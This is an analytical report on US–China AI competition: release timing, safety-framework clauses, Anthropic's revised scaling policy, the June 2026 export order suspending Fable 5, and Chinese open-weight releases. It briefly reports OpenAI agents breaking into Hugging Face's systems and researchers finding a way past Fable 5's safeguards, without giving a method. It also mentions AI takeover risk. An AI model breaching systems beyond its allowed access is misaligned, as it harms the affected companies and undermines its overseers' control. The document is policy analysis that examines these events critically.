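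### How much is a lead of four to seven months worth?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

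At that rate, the four to seven months by which AISI found Chinese open-weight models behind in hacking would equal a factor of about 2.2 to 3.9 in task length:

- **Four months:** 2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2
- **Seven months:** 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.9

If the leader could do 27-hour tasks, the follower could do tasks of about seven to 12 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, the same lag would have meant that the leader could do tasks only 1.5 to 2 times as long as the follower's. The same lead in months is therefore a bigger advantage when progress is faster, even without an intelligence explosion.

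This is only an illustration, because the lag and the doubling time measure different things. AISI measured hacking, while METR tested models mostly on software tasks. A model with four times the time horizon is also not four times as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

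The estimates for the best models are also rough. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, a new model was already estimated at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

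Evidence from inside the laboratories suggests that the horizons may not apply to ordinary jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises these projections, not METR's tests. If real work is this much harder for AI, neither country's laboratories are as close to automating it as the charts imply.

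### What if institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They expect that transformation to take longer than most AGI forecasters do, because people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and will set the pace. An AI might design a promising drug in a day, for example, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, which takes years unless regulators find a safe way to speed up trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

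A short lead matters less if countries take years to put new models to use. A country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces needed five years to make good use of a new model would gain little from having it six months before its rival. It would do better to improve its institutions, and a rival with slightly worse models but faster adoption could overtake it. Governments would also have some of those five years to regulate, which weakens the argument that there is no time to do so.

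Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks, and in their own tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff likewise found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably, so a model may not need to write good papers by itself to make research faster.

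The argument about institutions works best for medicine, education and most of the economy. It works less well for hacking, where an attacker needs no regulator's approval and few new colleagues, and for research inside an AI company, which can start using a new model the day training ends. These two areas matter most to the arguments of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project. A lead of a few months could therefore be important for a cyber agency but almost irrelevant to a health service.

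### The same forecasts as a reason to slow down

Some of the people who expect AGI soonest want AI development to slow down. Lifland and colleagues follow their prediction for 2027 with a call to pause or "substantially 'pace'" frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share their goals, and that using one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

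They also think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. If American security is weak, going faster could give China a better model to steal and leave America with no more time than before. This reverses the usual argument that competition with China is a reason to go faster. The extra speed would be of little use against China unless the United States first protected its laboratories.

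Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Dario Amodei has also proposed a way for developers to slow down, although his company says it is essential for America to stay ahead.

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can recommend opposite policies. They disagree mainly about whether the first country to build superhuman AI could control it, and whether China would stop if the United States did.

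A short forecast does rule out some policies on both sides. A new chip factory takes several years to build, so one started now would come too late to affect a race that ended in 2027. So would a treaty that took as long to negotiate. Governments that believed these forecasts would have to rely on measures that work within months, such as restricting access to existing chips and models, improving security at the laboratories, or agreeing to limit the largest training runs.

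## Has the rivalry changed when companies release frontier models?

American AI companies have brought some releases forward, delayed others and rewritten their safety rules, often citing competition. It is much harder to show that they meant competition with China. That would require knowing what a company would have done if all its competitors had been American, and companies rarely publish the release dates they abandon.

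### What would count as evidence?

| Kind of evidence | Would point to China | Would point to competition at home |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A company brings forward a date it had already set, soon after a Chinese release | It does so after an American competitor's release |
| Stated reasons | Executives name China when they have nothing to gain from doing so | They name American companies |
| Internal documents | Staff discuss a Chinese model when they choose the date | They discuss customers moving to Google or Anthropic |
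| Changes in rules | A safety rule loosens only if a foreign developer does something | Only an American company's conduct loosens it |

The timing of a release is weak evidence by itself that rivalry between states influenced it, because releases are now so frequent that almost every American model comes out soon after both a Chinese model and another American one. A company's stated reasons are weak evidence when it is asking the government for a favour. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but hardly any are public. The remaining evidence is the companies' written safety rules, whose dated versions outsiders can compare.

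If DeepSeek takes customers from OpenAI, OpenAI has a commercial reason to respond wherever DeepSeek is based. Rivalry between states affects a release only if the competitor's nationality changes the company's decision, for example because the company fears what the Chinese government would do with the technology.

### OpenAI's reaction to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, after DeepSeek's app had become the most popular free app in Apple's store, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model changed an American laboratory's release schedule, because it comes from the head of that laboratory.

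It is less clear that the schedule changed much. According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, Altman added that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed that he was referring to o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. The smaller version, o3-mini, came out on 31 January. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 was released, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so R1 doesn't seem to have changed that date. It could have changed other dates that OpenAI had not announced.

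Altman also called DeepSeek a "new competitor", a term he might have used for an American start-up. His post is good evidence that a Chinese company put pressure on OpenAI, but poor evidence that the rivalry between the two governments did.

### Shorter tests and the weeks after Kimi K3

In April 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Formal models of races predict this, but we can't tell from a comparison with GPT-4 whether the race among US companies or the race with China was responsible. OpenAI had no close competitor in either country when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by 2025 it had several in both.

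OpenAI gave another reason for changing its tests in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main set of safety rules. The company wrote that new reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. Competition may still be why it wanted to release models so often.

Kimi K3 gave American companies a new reason to hurry in July 2026, but OpenAI's best-documented decision of the following weeks favored caution over speed. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and its next model, Astra, appeared to be close to a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that the new monitoring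 required about 20% more compute. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said the model needed stronger safeguards than earlier ones (*OpenAI's Path to Astra*).

A company that cared only about staying ahead of Moonshot would not have accepted that disadvantage. But OpenAI may have hurried other products because of Kimi K3, and it might have been even more careful with Astra if the Chinese model had not existed.

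### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found 13 organisations with such frameworks. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they would consider competitors' models when judging the risk of their own. Such a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

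R1 does not seem to have started this practice. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, three months before R1, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their clauses in February 2025, soon after R1, but they had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks by then.

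OpenAI is the company most likely to have been reacting to DeepSeek. Its first framework had no such clause, and it added one in April 2025, less than three months after R1's release. But OpenAI was also following its American competitors' frameworks closely. In a footnote, it noted that two of its new types of safety report paralleled Anthropic's.

| Company and version | What a rival's conduct can change | Reason given | Whom the passage names |
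|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires | An unsafe release elsewhere limits how much OpenAI can reduce the total risk | "Another frontier AI model developer" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether a release is acceptably safe, and how well Google must protect the weights | A release adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards | "Other publicly available models" |
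| Anthropic, February 2026, as updated in July | Whether Anthropic promises to delay a model | If one company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace | "Other AI developers" |

None of these passages names China or an American company, so a rival of either nationality could trigger them.

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* opens more bluntly with "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

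Google has a looser test. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers the safeguards on other public models, among several factors, when it decides whether a release is safe enough. Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of model weights a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them.

Although the clauses name no country, Chinese releases may be the most likely to trigger them. Google compares its models with publicly available ones, and Microsoft specifically mentions open-weight models, the strongest of which are now Chinese. Open-weight models are also easier to check. Williams and colleagues point out that a company often can't see a competitor's safeguards, or even be sure how capable its own model is. But anyone can download Kimi K3 and confirm that its safeguards don't stop it from attempting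 cyberattacks. A company that wanted to justify weaker safeguards would find better evidence in Kimi K3 than in a closed American model.

A serious weakness in the reasoning behind these clauses is that harm often depends on how many people use a model. Even if a little-used model already gives dangerous medical advice, a company with a billion users can do enormous additional harm by dropping its safeguard against such advice. Criminals could also combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues also worry that small increases in risk could add up. If five companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, the total rises by about 28%. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

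### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under its earlier policy, the company had promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not.

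The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its rules in response to what competitors might do, much as American planners in the 1950s responded to missiles the Soviet Union might build.

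In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. A model might pass every quick test of biological knowledge, for instance, without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker.
2. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
3. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND finding that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

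In the second and third reasons, rivalry between states affects a company indirectly. The second is that the US government is less willing to regulate because it believes it is racing China, and a company may then hesitate to adopt restrictions that its competitors don't face. The third is that foreign governments might steal Anthropic's weights, so the company would have to protect them even if no Chinese laboratory could build a good model.

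Company statements to the press were vaguer. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In these quotations, neither Anthropic nor the executive specified whether the competitors were Chinese or American.

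Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives the closest thing to an internal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says the policy changed mainly because of flaws in the old version. Staff knew that if they declared a model too dangerous, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, which could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the line, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He also thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he chose not to name them.

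Karnofsky was defending his own work, and some readers didn't accept his account. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Another pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such policies had long discussed escape clauses for a company whose competitors rushed ahead. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still choose to pause, which leaves the decision to whoever leads the company when the question arises.

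### Whose lead matters to Anthropic?

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace Anthropic's research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

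The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking more care when further ahead. The promise also helps separate the two rivalries, because it depends on the lead over the nearest competitor. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic and the best Chinese company were seven months behind, Anthropic's lead would not grow if the Chinese company disappeared, but it might grow enough for the promise to apply if the American competitors did.

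Anthropic makes a second promise for cases where every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. The promise would not apply if even one competitor with such a model, in either country, lacked strong safety measures.

### Mythos Preview and models kept inside companies

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) says the model could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in software that people had believed to be highly secure. Ordinary commercial pressure doesn't explain this decision well, because Anthropic was giving up sales of its best model while OpenAI was still competing for the same customers.

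Concern about cyberattacks better explains why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and it doesn't require a foreign rival, since American criminals could also have used the model. But nationality may have mattered too. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview proved AI models are tools of national strategic importance. Goldstein also cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, which he presumes were aimed at China and Iran. A company can thus keep a model from the public while helping its government use AI against other states.

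The wide American lead in hacking made it easier for Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. But the company did not stop releasing frontier models, and by June it was selling a new one, Fable 5.

Keeping a model private can also help a company compete. Other companies can't distil a model whose outputs they never see, while its owner's staff can use it to write code and run experiments. If a model made its owner's research 1.7 times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, the company would make about ten weeks' worth of progress at its old speed in six weeks of exclusive use. It would gain roughly four weeks on a rival without such a model. If it released the model at once, the rival's researchers could use it too and might recover part of that gain. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, but that was an earlier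 model and probably had a smaller effect.

Safety rules can make this strategy easier. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour, and lists protection against misuse at scale under external release. Different rules are reasonable, since millions of anonymous customers pose risks that employees don't. But a company in a hurry could start using a model internally well before it had finished the safeguards for a public release. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and Anthropic's risk reports cover models that only its staff use.

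A company that withholds its best model loses revenue it could spend on more compute, and its customers may go to an American competitor that has released something better. Competition at home therefore gives it a strong reason to release, but the risk that Chinese laboratories will distill the model gives it a reason to wait. An American company can sue a domestic competitor for copying its model but has little hope of stopping a Chinese laboratory that way.

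This makes public release dates a poor measure of how fast companies are developing models. A company could stop releasing models altogether and still be racing to develop them. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 report, quoted by Goldstein, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

### Separating the two rivalries

Companies mention China more readily in some documents than in others. Anthropic discussed China at length in *2028*, which asked the US government for tighter chip controls. But Goldstein found that the word "China" never appeared in the analysis Anthropic wrote a month later on how to manage AI that improves itself. Executives' public remarks therefore do not reliably show which competitor they had in mind when they chose a release date.

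In his June essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests by outsiders and for the US government to have the power to block dangerous releases, as it can ground unsafe aircraft. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation. An American law would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but would do little to stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing its weights. A company that felt pressure mainly from China would have less reason to want such a law, although Amodei may also want it because he thinks the models are dangerous.

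Competition among American companies is probably the main direct pressure to release models quickly. Their models are closest to one another in ability and they compete for many of the same customers, while the best-known response to a Chinese model, Altman's post about R1, can't be tied to a release that came out earlier than planned. Chinese competition more visibly affects who gets access to a model and how well its owner protects it. The clearest example of a state changing a release was a government decision, the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models.

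The American restrictions of November 2026 offer a better test of whether rivalry with China makes American companies release models sooner. If the restrictions delay Chinese models by several months, as some commentators expect, companies that had been hurrying because of China should be able to take longer over safety tests. If American companies keep releasing models as fast as before, competition with one another is the more likely reason for their speed.

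## Why did Washington restrict its own companies' models in 2026?

Officials said they feared that people could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and use the models for hacking. They turned to export law because it let them act within hours and no other law clearly allowed them to stop a release. They also cited a risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but their decisions look more like a response to alarm about hacking than part of a plan to hold China back.

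### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme to test powerful models. As S&P Global (2026) reported, developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" who would get it first. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks kept a licensing requirement out of the order.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that look for flaws in important software to fix them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand, and that a person close to the company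 told Reuters officials had approved its release.

Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to have a licence to supply either model to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Three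 days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, and only organisations that officials had approved could get it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

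By then, Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for government research.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the discovery was. Sacks said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method worked only in a narrow set of cases and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

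Anthropic later tried the examples from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit the flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal risk from the examples was close to zero, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

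Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the examples don't show the worst that someone could have done with the method. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

That is hard to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and when a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may have become less worried during June, or officials may have feared something beyond Amazon's examples.

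The fix was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming.

### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and "rogue foreign governments" got the model.

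OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. It objected to making them permanent because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

The government never had to send OpenAI an order. Anthropic had lost its best product for more than two weeks after refusing a request, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to one. Kessler made the threat fairly clear in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) calls the result a licensing regime in effect, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along.

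### When does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to privately inform a company that it needs a licence for something the ordinary rules allow. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to.

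The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers:

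- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Military intelligence.** The department can require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

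The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California, for example, the law treats this as sending the designs to China. Without such a rule, a foreign government could get around the controls by sending someone to work in America.

But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and lawyers doubt that answering a prompt counts as one. A person using Fable 5 never sees its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued opinions that using software on someone else's computers is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

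Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

| Target | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good | Foreign employees who handle them; customers never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Arguable | Foreign customers who ask for them |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | All foreign customers |

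Lutnick's order was of the third kind. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the Commerce Department's best defence may be distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can distil a model through its API, as Anthropic says three have done, access to the model gives away some of the technology.

The same essay replies persuasively that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The government could answer that distillation is easier and more common, but that would be a reason to change the rule.

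Other lawyers are more sympathetic to the department. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the transfer before arguing about the technical details.

No court ruled on whether the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The company dropped the case once Fable 5 was available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could send another such letter, and the recipient would have no precedent to rely on.

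Export law may also favour open models over closed ones. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions, since nobody can contain weights once they are public. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. A developer that had published its weights might therefore have had a stronger legal defence than Anthropic, even though Anthropic kept its weights secret and could switch the model off.

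### Safety, China or improvisation?

The best evidence that the government was trying to deny the models to China is Lutnick's letter, which refers to foreign military intelligence. But he could use the military-intelligence power only by claiming that such a risk existed, so the reference is weaker evidence of his motive than it looks. Semafor also reported that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecoms company.

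Lutnick let Fable 5 go back on sale in London 18 days later with one extra filter, which doesn't fit this reading well. A worldwide ban could make sense as a measure against China because a Chinese agent could open an account in London, and the renewed sales restored the access that a spy or a distiller would want. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britons from using American models.

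Fear of hacking explains the sequence better. The order followed a report of a security problem and ended after Anthropic fixed the problem. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were ones that could use it for defence. But fear of hacking doesn't easily explain why the government didn't restrict GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic.

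Some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, but that hostility may have made officials quicker to force the company to comply. Anthropic's own publicity may also have contributed. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

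The order also seems improvised, whatever its motive. Lutnick used a power that nobody had used before, gave Anthropic no details of the threat, and reversed himself in less than three weeks. Rivalry with China is not needed to explain any of this. A government worried only about American criminals would have had the same reason to act, but it would have struggled to use export law, which applies only when there is a foreigner to restrict. Rivalry between states therefore explains the order's legal basis more clearly than its motive.

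### Did the order send customers to Chinese models?

Kahn argues that customers learned from the order not to rely on American models for anything essential. He says that more companies, especially in Europe, are talking about open models as a result, and that the most capable of these are Chinese. His reasoning is sound up to a point, since Washington can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on a German company's own servers the way it can switch off access to Fable 5 in Berlin.

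Kahn offers no adoption figures, though, and companies that talk about switching may not do it. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and one of them, Legion LegalTech, went to court to get Fable 5 back. The simplest precaution is a second American supplier. Using Chinese models could hurt a company's reputation, and Washington might ban them.

Usage data from a service that offers many companies' models would provide a better test. If the claim is right, Chinese models' share of usage should have risen after 12 June, and by more in Europe than in America. The comparison would need to end before 16 July, when the release of Kimi K3 would probably have raised the Chinese share anyway. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the effect is plausible but unproven.

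The order could also have helped China by driving away talent. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China. This too is a guess, but the order did lock some Anthropic researchers out of the company's best models.

### What would replace the letters?

Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had published his proposal for mandatory outside tests of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only on those grounds, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The letter had no published standard and no such protections.

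*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that Congress had before it by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Stage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | No binding federal safety standards |
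| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers need approval before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for unintended harm to third parties |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect, by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers.

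Open weights are a problem for all these schemes, because only approval before release, as in MONITOR, could still control them, and a mistake would be permanent. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "in interstate or foreign commerce". On a plain reading, that would include publishing its weights. A 2025 bill was more explicit. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have banned open-source release unless the developer complied with the bill's testing programme.

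Two proposals are difficult to reconcile with giving away model weights. Amodei's would require strong security for the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require companies to build the means to shut down their models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

Foreign models are even harder to regulate. FRONTIER's July definition seems broad enough to cover a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans, and a licensing law could stop American cloud providers from hosting an unapproved model. But evaluators can't work inside Moonshot's offices without Beijing's consent, and an American who won damages from the company might never collect them. To address this, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition with compatible safety rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to rivals. That might slow the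 development of new Chinese models, but it wouldn't affect weights that are already public.

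## Why do Chinese companies publish their weights, and will Beijing let them continue?

Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they have too few chips to serve the whole world, and partly because free models have brought them attention that young companies could not easily have bought. Beijing has allowed this so far and will probably continue to in the near future. Its draft export rules of October 2026 would give new open releases a nearly automatic licence. But they would also make a later clampdown easier, because officials could stop issuing licences.

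### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek set the pattern in January 2025 when it released the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying or telling DeepSeek, as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on R1's outputs.

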